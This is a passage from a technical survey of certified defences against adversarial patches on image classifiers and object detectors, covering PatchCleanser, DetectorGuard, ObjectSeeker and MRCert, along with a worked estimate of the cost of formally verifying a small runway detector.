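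A PAC certificate therefore can't provide the lower limit on worst-case recall, but random tests can provide an upper limit because any failure they find is real. For YOLO11x at 1/255, 137 of the 527 objects failed in at least one of the million tests, so worst-case recall under that pixel limit is at most 74%. This figure doesn't directly limit recall under patch attacks.

The guarantee is better suited to sensor noise, which Liu and colleagues say is the problem they had in mind, because noise isn't chosen to produce the worst image for the detector. If the assumed distribution matches a real camera's noise, a low failure rate is useful to know, although 2% could still be far too high for a system that processes many images per second.

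### The charge of unsound certificates

Brückner and colleagues, whose IoUCert method gives deterministic guarantees for smaller detectors, write that Liu and colleagues' method suffers from "unsound robustness certificates, even for small models", but they give no example. Liu and colleagues themselves say that PAC methods can't provide deterministic guarantees, and they call their result probabilistic throughout.

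The two statements are compatible for full-size models. If "robust" means that no image in the perturbation set causes a failure, the certificates are unsound, because the program can issue one even when such an image exists. If it means that failures are rare under the chosen distribution, the program certifies what it was designed to certify, with a stated chance of error.

Liu and colleagues describe a separate refinement step for small ReLU networks that bounds the distance to y by relaxing the ReLUs instead of sampling. They say that their experiments on a six-layer runway detector used sound verification. Their theorem states that this bound equals the true smallest distance, but the proof solves a relaxed problem, so it establishes only that the bound is no larger than the true distance. That is still enough to remove the ball safely.

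The printed pseudocode for the NMS check has a more serious gap. It separates boxes that certainly have the right class from boxes that only might, then checks only the second group for boxes that could delete the good one. A badly placed box that certainly has the right class, such as one around a neighbouring pedestrian, could therefore delete the good box without the program ever comparing them. The mathematical conditions cover this case, so the gap may be in the printed version but not in the code. Brückner and colleagues don't say whether they intended it.

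In Liu and colleagues' results, "certified robust accuracy" is the share of certified objects that survived the million random tests, and it exceeds 98% for every model. In work on classifiers, similar terms usually mean the share of all test images with a worst-case proof. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can themselves create security risks. A buyer who read the 98% as a worst-case figure would overestimate the detector's protection against even a faint gradient attack, and the figure gives no guarantee against a printed patch.

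## Detectors built so that patch robustness can be proved

Masking defences such as ObjectSeeker black out different parts of an image, run an ordinary network on each masked copy, and combine the outputs. If a mask covers the whole patch, the masked copy is the same whatever the patch contains, so running the network once on the clean image with that mask gives its output on that copy under any attack. The network can therefore be any size.

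However, the defence can't identify which copy is free of the patch, and the attacker may control the answers from all the others. The proof therefore depends on how the defence combines the answers. Chong Xiang and Prateek Mittal of Princeton University worked on three such systems: PatchCleanser for classifiers, and DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker for detectors. DetectorGuard limits how much of a network the patch can reach instead of using masks.

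### Enough masks for every position

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) assumes that the defender knows an upper limit on the patch's size but not its position or content. The masks it applies to the image must be large enough that at least one covers the patch wherever it is.

Along one side of the image, let the patch be p pixels wide, and place masks of width m at pixels 0, s, 2s and so on, where s is the stride. A patch that starts at pixel s falls inside the second mask. The hardest patch for the first mask starts one pixel earlier, at s − 1, and ends at pixel s + p − 2. The first mask ends at pixel m − 1, so it covers this patch if

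m ≥ p + s − 1.

In an image n pixels wide, the patch has n − p + 1 possible starting points. With k masks along each side, each mask has to handle about 1/k of them, so s = (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up.

In a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch covers 2% of the picture and can start at 193 positions along each side. With six masks per side, the stride is 33 pixels and each mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back to stay inside the image. The resulting 6 × 6 = 36 square masks cover the patch at all 193² = 37,249 possible positions, and each mask hides about 8% of the picture. With only two masks per side, each mask would have to be 128 pixels wide and would hide a third of the picture.

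### Why two rounds of masking are enough

Most neighbouring masks in this example overlap by only 31 pixels, so for most positions exactly one of the 36 masks covers the patch. The attacker may control the other 35 predictions, so a majority vote would offer no protection.

PatchCleanser instead checks whether a prediction stays the same when it adds a second mask. It first classifies the 36 masked copies. If they all get the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the most common one, adds each of the 36 masks to that copy in turn, and classifies the results. If all the results for one copy get the same label, it returns that label. If no copy passes this test, it returns the most common label from the first step.

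To certify an image, the program checks that the network classifies the clean image correctly under every choice of one or two masks. If it does, no patch within the size limit can make the defence return a wrong label, because each of the three ways to return one leads to a contradiction:

- If all 36 first-round labels agreed on a wrong label, the mask that covers the patch would have given a wrong label too. But that masked copy contains no adversarial pixels, and the network classifies it correctly.
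- If a wrong minority label passed the second round, every added mask would have left it unchanged. But one of the added masks covers the patch, and the network classifies that copy correctly.
- If the most common label was wrong and the defence returned it by default, the mask that covers the patch would have given a minority label, the correct one. Any second mask leaves that label unchanged, so the defence would already have returned it.

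With 36 masks there are 36 single maskings and 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs, so there are 666 different images to classify. The published procedure loops over all 1,296 ordered pairs, which covers the same 666 images but checks each pair twice. Interval bound propagation at every position would take about as much computation as 74,500 ordinary runs and would probably prove nothing about a network this large.

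### PatchCleanser's accuracy and running time

Before PatchCleanser, the leading certified classifiers limited how much of the image could influence each part of the decision. De-randomized smoothing, for example, shows the network one small region at a time and takes a vote, so a patch can change only the votes from regions it touches. BagCert (Metzen and Yatsura) and PatchGuard use networks in which each internal feature depends on a small area of the image. These designs discard information that a classifier needs, which lowers their accuracy on clean images. The table gives results in percent for a patch that covers 2% of an ImageNet photograph or 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

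| Defence | ImageNet clean | ImageNet certified | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified | Time per ImageNet image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9 | 62.1 | 98.7 | 89.1 | 672 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 26.0 | 83.9 | 47.3 | 44 |
| BagCert | 45.3 | 22.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 | 14 |
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4 | 14.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 4,740 |

PatchCleanser used a vision transformer that scores 84.8% on ImageNet without a defence, and masking lowers its clean accuracy by less than one point. PatchCleanser takes about 40 times as long as the undefended network. Using four masks instead of 36 reduces the time to 79 milliseconds but also lowers certified accuracy to 44.3%.

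The method works with any classifier, but the classifier has to tolerate missing pixels. Xiang and colleagues trained theirs on images with two random squares blacked out. On CIFAR-10, this raised the transformer's certified accuracy from 77.5% to 89.1%, and a convolutional network's from 39.4% to 78.8%.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed patch shape. Six sets of rectangular masks cover every rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image, from long strips to squares. On 500 ImageNet images, the system certified 49.8% against all these shapes, compared with 68.2% against squares alone. If the real patch is larger than the defender assumed, the proof does not apply.

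The proofs cover 63.6% of another 1,000 ImageNet images. On the same images, an attack with 100 steps at one random position left accuracy at 77.2%, and one with 200 steps at ten positions lowered it to 69.9%. The defence's worst-case accuracy on these images is therefore between 63.6% and 69.9%. The patches came from attacks on the undefended transformer, so an attack designed for the masking procedure might lower the upper limit further.

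### Unexplained evidence in DetectorGuard

PatchCleanser's rule depends on whether the masked copies of an image all get the same single label. A detector returns a list of boxes instead, and a mask that hides one pedestrian changes that list even when there is no attack. Xiang and Mittal therefore keep the detector's boxes unchanged and use a robust classifier to check whether the detector has missed any objects.

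DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector on the whole image. In parallel, a second network, BagNet, divides the image into small overlapping areas and computes a feature for each. If each area is r pixels wide and neighbouring areas are s pixels apart, a patch of width p can affect at most (p + r − 1)/s features along each axis, rounded up. With r = 33 and s = 8, a 32-pixel patch affects at most 8 × 8 = 64 features. On a 416 × 416 image, that would be about 2% of all features.

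Each feature provides evidence for each class, and DetectorGuard replaces negative evidence with zero. It then slides a window over the features, classifies each window from its combined evidence, and adds the window's class scores to every location inside it. To map where objects seem to be, it marks a location as occupied if its highest total for any class other than background exceeds a threshold.

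The program then compares this map with the detector's boxes. It erases any occupied locations inside a box, since the detector has already accounted for them. If a dense cluster of occupied locations remains after the program has checked every box, the system raises an alert and returns no boxes. Otherwise it returns the detector's boxes unchanged, including any that match nothing on the map. This lets the system keep the accuracy of the ordinary detector even though the robust classifier often misses objects.

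Replacing negative evidence with zero makes a proof possible. Suppose a window contains 100 features that each provide 0.5 units of evidence for "pedestrian", or 50 in total. A patch that reaches 64 of them can reduce their contribution to zero but no lower, so at least 18 units remain. Without this limit, one corrupted feature could contribute −1,000 and cancel all the others.

To certify an object, the program first checks that the detector finds it in the clean image. Then, for each patch position, it zeroes all the evidence the patch could reach and recomputes the map. The object passes if a dense cluster remains inside its true box for every position. Under any attack, the map contains at least this cluster. Only a predicted box that overlaps the object can erase part of the cluster, and such a box already counts as a detection. Without such a box, the cluster stays and triggers the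 alert.

### Half-images in ObjectSeeker

DetectorGuard can certify an object only if the robust classifier detects it, and such classifiers are much less accurate than ordinary ones. ObjectSeeker avoids this limit by using the ordinary detector throughout. It also needs no estimate of the patch's size, because its masks cover everything on one side of a line.

In the standard setting, Xiang and colleagues draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal evenly spaced lines across the image. For each line, the program blacks out each side in turn and runs the detector on the result, which gives 120 masked images. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two masks covers the patch completely.

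ObjectSeeker also runs the detector on the original image to get the base boxes. In a normal picture, this gives a good base box for each object, while the masked copies add dozens of duplicates ("masked boxes"), many around only part of an object. Filtering by IoU would miss many of these duplicates. For example, a box around the left half of a motorbike lies entirely inside the box around the whole motorbike, but their IoU is only 0.5. ObjectSeeker therefore measures how much of the masked box the base box covers, which is 100% in this example. It discards a masked box if a base box of the same class covers more than τ = 60% of it.

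If an attack has removed an object's base box, the masked boxes for that object pass this filter. The program groups the remaining masked boxes that largely contain one another and replaces each group with the smallest box that encloses it. It then outputs these merged boxes and all the base boxes.

### Why a good box survives the pruning

When a mask covers the patch, the attacker can't prevent the detector from finding a box M in that masked copy of the image. But the attacker can still manipulate the base boxes so that one of them makes the filter discard M. The proof must show that any base box that can do this covers part of the object.

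Let G be the true box and B a base box that causes the filter to discard M. Then B covers more than τ|M| of M's area. At most |M \ G| of that area, the part of M outside the object, can be wasted on background. So B covers more than τ|M| − |M \ G| of the object, and ObjectSeeker certifies the object if

(τ|M| − |M \ G|) / |G| > T

for at least one suitable M at every patch position. T is the share of the object that the output box must cover. If the filter keeps M, the guarantee also holds, because M covers at least as much of the object as this bound requires and merging can only enlarge it.

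Suppose the object is 100 × 100 pixels and the mask hides its right side. The detector finds a 65 × 100 box that includes 60 columns of the object and 5 columns of background. A base box that removes this box must cover more than 0.6 × 6,500 − 500 = 3,400 square pixels of the object, or 34%. The object passes with T = 0.2 but not with T = 0.5. With τ = 0.6, the bound cannot exceed 60%, even if M fits the object exactly.

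The certification program runs the detector on the 120 masked copies of the clean image. It can reuse the detected boxes for every patch position, so each extra position needs only a small geometric calculation. Because the procedure combines a proof about the pruning rule with ordinary tests of the detector, it works for detectors of any size.

### An alert, any overlap, or a good box

DetectorGuard counts an alert as success, while ObjectSeeker must return a box. In the main experiments, however, ObjectSeeker uses T = 0, so the box only has to overlap the object by any amount. The condition then requires only that more than 40% of M's area lie on the object.

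This criterion is so loose that an alert and a box are formally equivalent, as Xiang and colleagues point out. Instead of raising an alert, DetectorGuard could return one box around the entire image for each class. Every object would lie inside a box with the right label, so the system would have the same certified recall, but a driver couldn't use the boxes to locate the objects.

An attacker could exploit the same loophole in DetectorGuard by making the ordinary detector output a single box around the whole image. That box would cover all the evidence on the map, so DetectorGuard would raise no alert, and every object would count as detected under the criterion.

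ObjectSeeker also has a variant with a guarantee on IoU, but only for patches far from the object. It applies a stricter filter to boxes that lie well away from the mask, where the object is fully visible. The filter discards a masked box only if another box has an IoU above 0.8 with it. If A is the area of the object that M misses, B the area they share and C the area of M outside the object, the surviving box has an IoU with the object of more than

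(0.8B − 0.2C) / (A + B + C).

For a 100 × 100 object and a box of the same size shifted 10 pixels sideways, the bound is (7,200 − 200)/11,000 = 0.64. A 20-pixel shift lowers the bound to exactly 0.5, so the object fails at the usual threshold even though its IoU with the shifted box is 0.67.

### Certified recall on, near and far from the object

Xiang and colleagues tested both systems with a square patch that covers 1% of the image, and they grouped patch positions into three classes. An over-patch overlaps the object's box, a far patch is separated from the object by more than 10% of the image's height and width, and a close patch is in between. The attacker may choose any position within a class. Certified recall was the same for over-patches as for patches anywhere, so the last column of the table also gives the guarantee for a patch at any position.

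VOC and COCO contain everyday photographs with 20 and 80 object classes, and KITTI contains pictures taken from a car. The researchers set the confidence threshold so that clean recall was 80% on VOC and KITTI and 60% on COCO. All rows below use YOLOR, a one-stage detector whose average precision (AP) without a defence is 94.3% on VOC, 70.3% on COCO and 93.2% on KITTI.

| Dataset and defence | Clean AP (%) | Far (%) | Close (%) | Over or anywhere (%) |
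|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ObjectSeeker with labels | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker without labels | 93.2 | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 |
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker with labels | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker without labels | 69.8 | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 69.6 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| KITTI, ObjectSeeker with labels | 92.9 | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 |
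| KITTI, ObjectSeeker without labels | 93.0 | 82.6 | 49.0 | 10.3 |
| KITTI, DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 0.7 |

DetectorGuard can't certify labels, so the fair comparison is with ObjectSeeker's certificates that ignore labels. ObjectSeeker certifies more objects in every case and loses at most 1.4 points of clean AP. Still, when the attacker can put the patch anywhere, at least 78% of the objects in each dataset have no guarantee, including about 90% of those in the driving images.

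Certified recall for far patches on KITTI, at 82.3%, is higher than the clean recall of 80% because the two use different criteria. Clean recall requires an IoU above 0.5, while certified recall accepts any overlap. Under the same criterion, worst-case recall can never exceed clean recall. With the IoU variant and a threshold of 0.5, certified recall for far patches was 48.3% on VOC and 37.8% on COCO.

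Requiring a detection to cover more than a small part of the object lowers certified recall most for over-patches. When Xiang and colleagues averaged the VOC results over different values of T, certified recall was 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for close patches and 4.35% for over-patches.

The attack itself causes part of the difficulty. About 10% of VOC objects and 47% of COCO objects are smaller than the patch, which can cover many of them. The half-image masks also hide everything on one side of the patch. If a 64-pixel patch is at the centre of a 200 × 200 object in a 640-pixel image, the best mask leaves a strip at most 68 pixels wide visible on one side of the object. Because the lines are 21 pixels apart, the strip may be as narrow as 48 pixels. The detector must therefore recognise the object from 24% to 34% of its area.

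Square masks of the kind PatchCleanser uses would leave more of the object visible. With 11 masks along each side, or 121 in total, the formula gives a mask width of 116 pixels. Such a mask leaves at least 66% of this object visible, with about the same number of detector runs. ObjectSeeker's pruning proof works with any set of masks that is certain to cover the patch, but to choose square masks the defender would have to know the patch's maximum size. Xiang and colleagues used only half-image masks and combinations of them, so the gain in certified recall is unknown.

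The half-images have a clear advantage against far and close patches. Certified recall barely changed as the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, with the defence's settings unchanged. Long, thin patches also made little difference.

Two patches are much harder to certify against than one. With two patches of 0.5% each on 200 VOC images, the reported certified recall was 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for over-patches. These figures are estimates, not proofs, because the program checked only one in 2,500 pairs of positions.

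### The cost of 121 detector runs

DetectorGuard roughly doubles the running time of the ordinary detector. ObjectSeeker in its standard setting runs the detector 121 times per image, once on each masked copy and once on the original. With fewer masked copies, it runs faster but certifies fewer objects. When ObjectSeeker is limited to less than about 20 times the ordinary detector's running time, DetectorGuard certifies more objects.

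The masked copies don't depend on one another, so several graphics processors can process them in parallel. With 10 lines in each direction and images 1,280 pixels wide, one processor took 771 milliseconds per image and eight took 117. Reducing the image size to 640 pixels cut the eight-processor time to 40 milliseconds, or 25 images per second, while certified recall on VOC fell only from 58.8% to 58.4%, presumably for far patches. At 320 pixels, recall fell to 41.2%. A car could run the defence at video speed, but it would need eight graphics processors for a single camera.

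### Invented objects and false alarms

Neither proof rules out phantom objects, because both systems accept the detector's boxes without verifying that the objects exist. If the patch makes the detector report a pedestrian on an empty road, DetectorGuard finds no matching evidence on its map, but it treats the mismatch as an ordinary miss by the weaker classifier and returns the box. ObjectSeeker also returns every base box, and it adds boxes from the masked copies, which give the patch more chances to create a phantom.

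ObjectSeeker protects against hiding attacks because a box from any one masked copy can enter the output. Requiring every copy to contain the box would stop a patch from creating a phantom object on its own, since the box would also have to appear in a copy without the patch. But the patch could then hide a real object by suppressing it in a single copy, and even without an attack, an object would disappear whenever one of the masks covered it.

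Xiang and colleagues suggest running a separate classifier on each output box and removing boxes whose labels don't match the classifier's. They describe this as an empirical defence, so it comes with no proof. It could also weaken the existing guarantee, because an attacker who fools the classifier could get a real object's box removed.

DetectorGuard also raises false alarms. With YOLOR, it did so on 5.2% of clean images from VOC, 2.4% from COCO and 0.2% from KITTI. At 25 images per second, even the lowest rate would mean a false alert every 20 seconds on average. During an alert the system returns no boxes, so a car using it has to brake, hand over to a driver or rely on other sensors.

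An attacker could also trigger alerts deliberately. DetectorGuard is designed to raise an alert when a patch hides a certified object and leaves no box on it. It also sets a minimum but no maximum on the evidence from each feature, so a patch on a blank wall could probably create enough evidence to cause an alert with no object nearby. The guarantee would still hold, but the car could not drive past the wall normally.

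ObjectSeeker never raises alerts. The tradeoff is that it outputs extra boxes when pruning fails, which slightly lowers its precision on clean images. Without pruning, precision would be very low.

### Certificates for images that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser and ObjectSeeker certify clean test images whose true labels are known. A deployed system receives images that may already contain a patch, and it does not have their true labels. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to certify the system's answer for such an image.

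If PatchCleanser's two-mask check is repeated with the network's own prediction in place of the true label, it rejects every successfully attacked version of a certified image, even though PatchCleanser returns the right label for it. Suppose a patch changes the prediction for a certified image from "dog" to "cat". The mask that covers the patch restores "dog", so the masked predictions can't all agree with "cat", and the check rejects the image.

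MRCert starts with the same check. If that check fails, it looks for a mask after which adding any two more masks does not change the label, and returns that label. The first mask is meant to remove the patch, and the other two test whether the prediction is stable without it. MRCert issues a certificate only if the prediction passes a stricter test with one more mask.

The certificate covers every image that adding one patch to the received image could produce. If the received image already contains a patch, the original image is one of these, because another patch in the same place could restore the original pixels. The system must therefore give the original image the same label as the certified one. That label can still be wrong if the network misclassifies the original image. The argument also assumes that the received image contains at most one patch.

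To estimate in advance how often this works, Zhou and colleagues check whether a clean test image keeps its label under any four masks. With 36 masks, there are 66,711 combinations of one to four, about 100 times as many as in PatchCleanser's check. The network also has to recognise images with much more of their content masked. For 16-pixel patches on ImageNet, they report 35.1% "adversarial certified accuracy", their measure of how often the method certifies patched images. They report that PatchCURE, an earlier masking defence, fails completely on this measure, as expected from the argument about "dog" and "cat".

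MRCert returns one label for a whole image, so it doesn't improve the certified recall of DetectorGuard or ObjectSeeker. A similar certificate would be useful for detectors, because ObjectSeeker can't identify which of the objects in front of a car have a guarantee. Extending MRCert to detectors would require testing whether lists of boxes agree, and a mask may remove a real object from a list even when there is no attack.

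## A patch query on a small detector, worked through

Verifiers can handle a small anchor-based detector when the whole image changes according to a single number, such as brightness. They can also handle a patch with any content at any position, but only on a classifier. As of early October 2026, no published work appears to prove that a detector finds an object whatever a patch shows and wherever it lies. The example below is therefore an illustration, and its compute requirements are estimates. It uses the larger YOLOv3-tiny runway detector of Brückner and colleagues, which reads 128 × 128 images, and adds a patch to the query.

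### The closest published queries

*Benchmarking Formal Verification for Autonomous Driving in the Wild* (Luo, Ma and Han, 2023) proposed verification problems for driving systems, including a "patch-level disturbance" for object detection. The traffic-sign benchmark CCTSDB-YOLO entered the verification competition the same year. The competition's reports don't describe the benchmark, so its connection to the proposal is unclear.

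CCTSDB-YOLO was still in use in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list 39 instances with a total time limit of 3.8 hours. α,β-CROWN earned the maximum score on CCTSDB-YOLO and the other five benchmarks in its track. The table lists two free inputs for CCTSDB-YOLO, which can't represent a patch with free colours. That figure may be wrong, because the table appears to contain at least one copying error. It gives the same range of 1 to 308 free inputs for the separate YOLO benchmark, whose images contain 8,112 values, and for a set of database networks.

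### 225 windows for 12,769 positions

Suppose the image shows one runway and the attacker has a 16 × 16 patch. The patch covers 256 pixels, or 1.6% of the image, and can start at 113 places along each side, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 positions.

The verifier can group these positions into windows, using the same covering rule as PatchCleanser's masks. If windows start every 8 pixels, each must be 16 + 8 − 1 = 23 pixels wide. Along each side, they start at pixels 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 104, and the last one starts at 105 to stay inside the image. That makes 15 windows per side and 225 in total. Within a window, the verifier lets all 23 × 23 × 3 = 1,587 colour values vary freely.

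Every patch position lies inside at least one window, so if the verifier proves all 225 windows safe, no 16 × 16 patch can make the detector fail on this image.

### Input and output conditions for one window

Let x⁰ be the original image and W the set of colour values in one window. The allowed images x satisfy

0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every i in W, and xᵢ = x⁰ᵢ everywhere else.

Let b(x) be the detector's highest-scoring box and g the true box. The property to prove is that

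score(b(x)) ≥ 0.15 and IoU(b(x), g) ≥ 0.5

for every allowed x. Brückner and colleagues used both thresholds when they trained the model. It has only one class, so the label can't be wrong.

The competition's file format can already list the 225 windows as alternatives. Its 2026 version also supports nonlinear operations, according to Ladner and colleagues, so a specification might include the IoU test directly instead of adding it to the network as extra layers.

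### From the window to 240 candidate boxes

The standard YOLOv3-tiny alternates 3 × 3 convolutions with pooling layers that halve the width and height of the grid. Each convolution extends the window's influence by one cell on every side, and each pooling layer makes a cell cover more of the image. The table shows this for a window near the centre, starting at pixel 56 in both directions.

| Convolutional layer | Grid | Cells the window can affect |
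|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 × 128 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 64 × 64 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 32 × 32 | 9.8% |
| 4 | 16 × 16 | 19% |
| 5 | 8 × 8 | 56% |
| 6 | 4 × 4 | 100% |

The detector predicts boxes on the 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 grids, with three anchors per cell, which gives 192 + 48 = 240 candidates. The 8 × 8 grid also receives features from the 4 × 4 grid, so the patch can influence every candidate.

Each candidate has four offsets, a confidence score and a class score, so the network has 1,440 outputs. Linear bounds on these outputs need about 2.3 million coefficients (1,440 × 1,587) for the pixels in the window. The coefficients take up less than 10 megabytes, so the final bounds avoid the memory problem that Liu and colleagues estimated a full-size YOLO model would have.

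The verifier next compares the limits on the candidates' scores, as in the brightness tests. To prove the window safe, it must show that no badly placed candidate can get the highest score.

The proof must also show that the predicted box stays close to the true one. Suppose the true box is 50 × 35 pixels, which matches one of the model's anchors, and the detector predicts it exactly with all four offsets at zero. In this model, an offset o multiplies the anchor's width or height by (2σ(o))², and on the coarser grid it moves the centre by 32(2σ(o) − 1) pixels. If the verifier can prove that each offset stays between −0.2 and 0.2, the lowest IoU is 0.66 and the box passes. With limits of −0.4 and 0.4, the lowest IoU is 0.41 and the proof fails. To pass, the verifier must keep each offset within about ±0.32, even though every colour value in the window can take its full range.

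### When a window fails

A counterexample for a window isn't always a real patch attack, because it may change all 529 pixels in the window, about twice as many as the patch covers. Testing whether it is real takes little compute. For each of the 8 × 8 = 64 patch positions in the window, the verifier keeps the altered pixels at that position, restores all the others, and runs the detector. If the detector fails on any of the 64 resulting images, the attack is real and the original image is unsafe.

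If none does, the window must be split into four windows of side 19, which together cover the same patch positions, 16 each. Those that still fail can be split into windows of side 17 and then into single positions. Splitting one window all the way down adds 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 queries. Doing this for every window would take more queries than checking the 12,769 positions directly, so windows save time only if most pass early.

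Running an ordinary patch attack before the verifier would avoid wasted work, because one successful patch proves that the detector isn't robust on that image. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* suggests that some attacks would succeed. Its attack, which uses only the detector's output scores, suppressed detections in 77.5% of cases on YOLOv5, 89.7% on Faster R-CNN and 59.1% on YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. Those models and patch sizes differ from the ones here, so the percentages don't predict how many runway images would fail.

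### An estimate of 12 hours per image

Brückner and colleagues' program took an average of 191 seconds per image to verify this model under a brightness change of 0.1. At that speed, 225 queries would take about 12 hours. The next table shows how this estimate depends on window size.

| Window side | Queries | Free colour values | Hours at 191 seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (one position) | 12,769 | 768 | 677 |
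| 19 | 841 | 1,083 | 45 |
| 23 | 225 | 1,587 | 12 |
| 24 | 169 | 1,728 | 9 |
| 31 | 64 | 2,883 | 3 |

Windows with a 24-pixel side need noticeably fewer queries than 23-pixel windows because the fifteenth 23-pixel window in each row adds only one new starting point. The last column assumes every query takes the same time, but larger windows give looser bounds and their queries would probably take longer.

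The 191 seconds is a poor estimate even for other brightness changes. The mean time for the same model ranged from 10 seconds at a change of 0.01 to 593 seconds at 0.5. For 225 queries, that is between 39 minutes and 37 hours. If every query ran to the 1,800-second limit, one image would take 4.7 days and the result would still be "unknown". Processing the windows in parallel on separate machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. All these times are for average pooling, and max pooling would take much longer.

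### Why patch bounds should be looser

A brightness change shifts every pixel by the same amount. If a first-layer filter has 14 weights of 0.1 and 13 weights of −0.1, raising all 27 inputs by 0.1 changes its output by only 0.01, because most of the weights cancel. A patch can raise the inputs with positive weights and lower the others. If the inputs start at 0.5 and the patch can set them anywhere from 0 to 1, the output can change by up to 1.35, or 135 times as much.

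Splitting also works much better for brightness than for patches. Ten halvings reduce the brightness range in each branch to 1/1,024 of its original width, which tightens the bounds throughout the network. In a patch query, halving the range of one colour value leaves the other 1,586 ranges unchanged, so the verifier has to split on neurons instead. The central window can affect about 94,000 of the network's 563,000 activations, and many of them are likely to be unstable.

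A rough comparison with image noise suggests how hard the query is. Suppose all 49,152 colour values in the image have equal weight in a linear score. Moving the 1,587 values in a window by 0.5 each would then change the score as much as moving every value by 0.016, or about four brightness steps out of 255. Cohen and colleagues certified only 28% of runway boxes under noise of 0.0008, one-twentieth as much. This suggests that 12 hours is optimistic for a detector without special training, but it doesn't show that the patch query would fail, because they used a different network and a verifier without branch and bound.

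The smaller model would be a better first test. An 8 × 8 patch covers the same 1.6% of a 64 × 64 image, and 225 windows of 11 × 11 pixels cover all its positions, with only 363 free values per window. If each window took 20 seconds, the model's mean time for a brightness change of 0.1, one image would take about 77 minutes.

### When the patch covers the runway

If a patch covers the runway completely, the detector can't be expected to find it. The attacker could print grass on the patch, and the image would be the same whether or not there was a runway underneath. A detector that detected a runway there would also detect one in an identical image of plain grass.

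The position set should therefore exclude patches that hide more than half of the true box. For all other positions, the detector should still reach an IoU of 0.5. These rules are compatible because if a patch covers up to half the runway's length from one end, a box around the visible part still has an IoU of at least 0.5. A rule that accepted any overlap would be easier to prove, but it wouldn't ensure that the landing system knows where the runway is.

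The excluded share is small and depends on the object's size. A 16 × 16 patch can hide at most 15% of a 50 × 35 runway, so no patch positions are excluded. For a 25 × 17 runway, 72 positions are excluded, or 0.6% of the total, and for a 13 × 13 runway, 188 are excluded, or 1.5%. Any published result should include these figures, because a rule that excludes too many positions would make the detector look safer than it is.

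Windows also cause a problem near small runways. A 16 × 16 patch can cover at most 60% of the 25 × 17 runway, but a 23 × 23 window can cover 92% of it. The verifier would probably find a counterexample for that window even if no permitted patch could make the detector fail. The verifier should use smaller windows around the object from the start, and check single patch positions next to the excluded ones.

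### Fewer positions and smaller receptive fields

The most direct way to shorten the run is to leave out positions where nobody could put a patch. If the patch must lie on the ground, and the ground fills the lower half of the image, 105 windows are enough and the 12-hour estimate falls below 6 hours. The restriction must reflect a physical limit on the attacker, because the guarantee no longer covers patches elsewhere in the image.

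A patch can work without covering the object, so distance from the object is not a good reason to leave out a position. *DPatch* (2018) describes a 40 × 40 patch that the attacker doesn't have to place on a particular object. The patch reduced YOLO's mean average precision from 65.7% to about zero. For patches trained and tested on YOLOv5n, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports 83.94% for those on the object and 39.41% for those outside it, where a lower figure indicates a stronger attack. On YOLOv2, patches on the object were stronger, at 6.33% compared with 20.72% for those outside it.

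A network with small receptive fields would limit how far a patch's influence spreads. DetectorGuard's proof relies on this, but its BagNet only classifies parts of the image, without predicting boxes. If each BagNet feature covers 33 × 33 pixels and neighbouring features are 8 pixels apart, a 128 × 128 image has 144 features, and a 23 × 23 window can affect 49 of them, or about a third. In YOLOv3-tiny, the same window can affect every cell in the last layers. But a feature that covers only 33 pixels across can't include both ends of a 50-pixel runway, so the detector would need another way to determine the box's width.

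### Certified training and group-sparse bounds

Certified training could save the most time. If it made interval bound propagation (IBP) tight enough to prove every window safe, checking an image would take about as much computation as running the detector 450 times. The closest evidence comes from small-image classifiers that Chiang and colleagues trained this way, which lost much of their clean accuracy. A detector might lose more, because it must also predict accurate box edges.

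Certified training doesn't remove the need for a stronger verifier either. Ladner and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained for certification at a limit of 2/255. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.58% of questions for the standard network and 14.33% for a wider version. The wider network had higher clean accuracy (85.37% vs. 83.54%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28% vs. 66.04%).

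The group-sparse method of Nakagawa and colleagues covers all the groups in one query, but its semidefinite relaxation would be far too large for this detector. The relaxation's matrix has a row for every input and every neuron, which comes to about 1,100 rows for their larger MNIST network and would come to about 612,000 for this detector. The full matrix would have 375 billion entries and, at eight bytes each, would need about 3,000 gigabytes, not counting the solver's other memory use.

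Part of the idea would still work with CROWN, which ends with a lower bound that is linear in the pixels. The verifier can minimize this bound for each of the 64 patch positions and keep the lowest value, instead of letting all 529 pixels in the window change at once. The result is still sound because the linear bound holds for any change to the pixels in the window. If every pixel could lower the bound equally, this would reduce the total drop by 52%, with almost no extra computation. It would not tighten the bounds on early layers, where a small filter fits entirely inside the patch. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's results for few-pixel attacks on classifiers support the approach, but nobody appears to have tested it with patches on a detector.

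### Several objects and NMS

With several objects, the verifier can reuse the 225 windows and the first set of bounds for every object, because the allowed images don't depend on which object it is checking. Branching is harder to share, since a split that helps with one object may do nothing for another.

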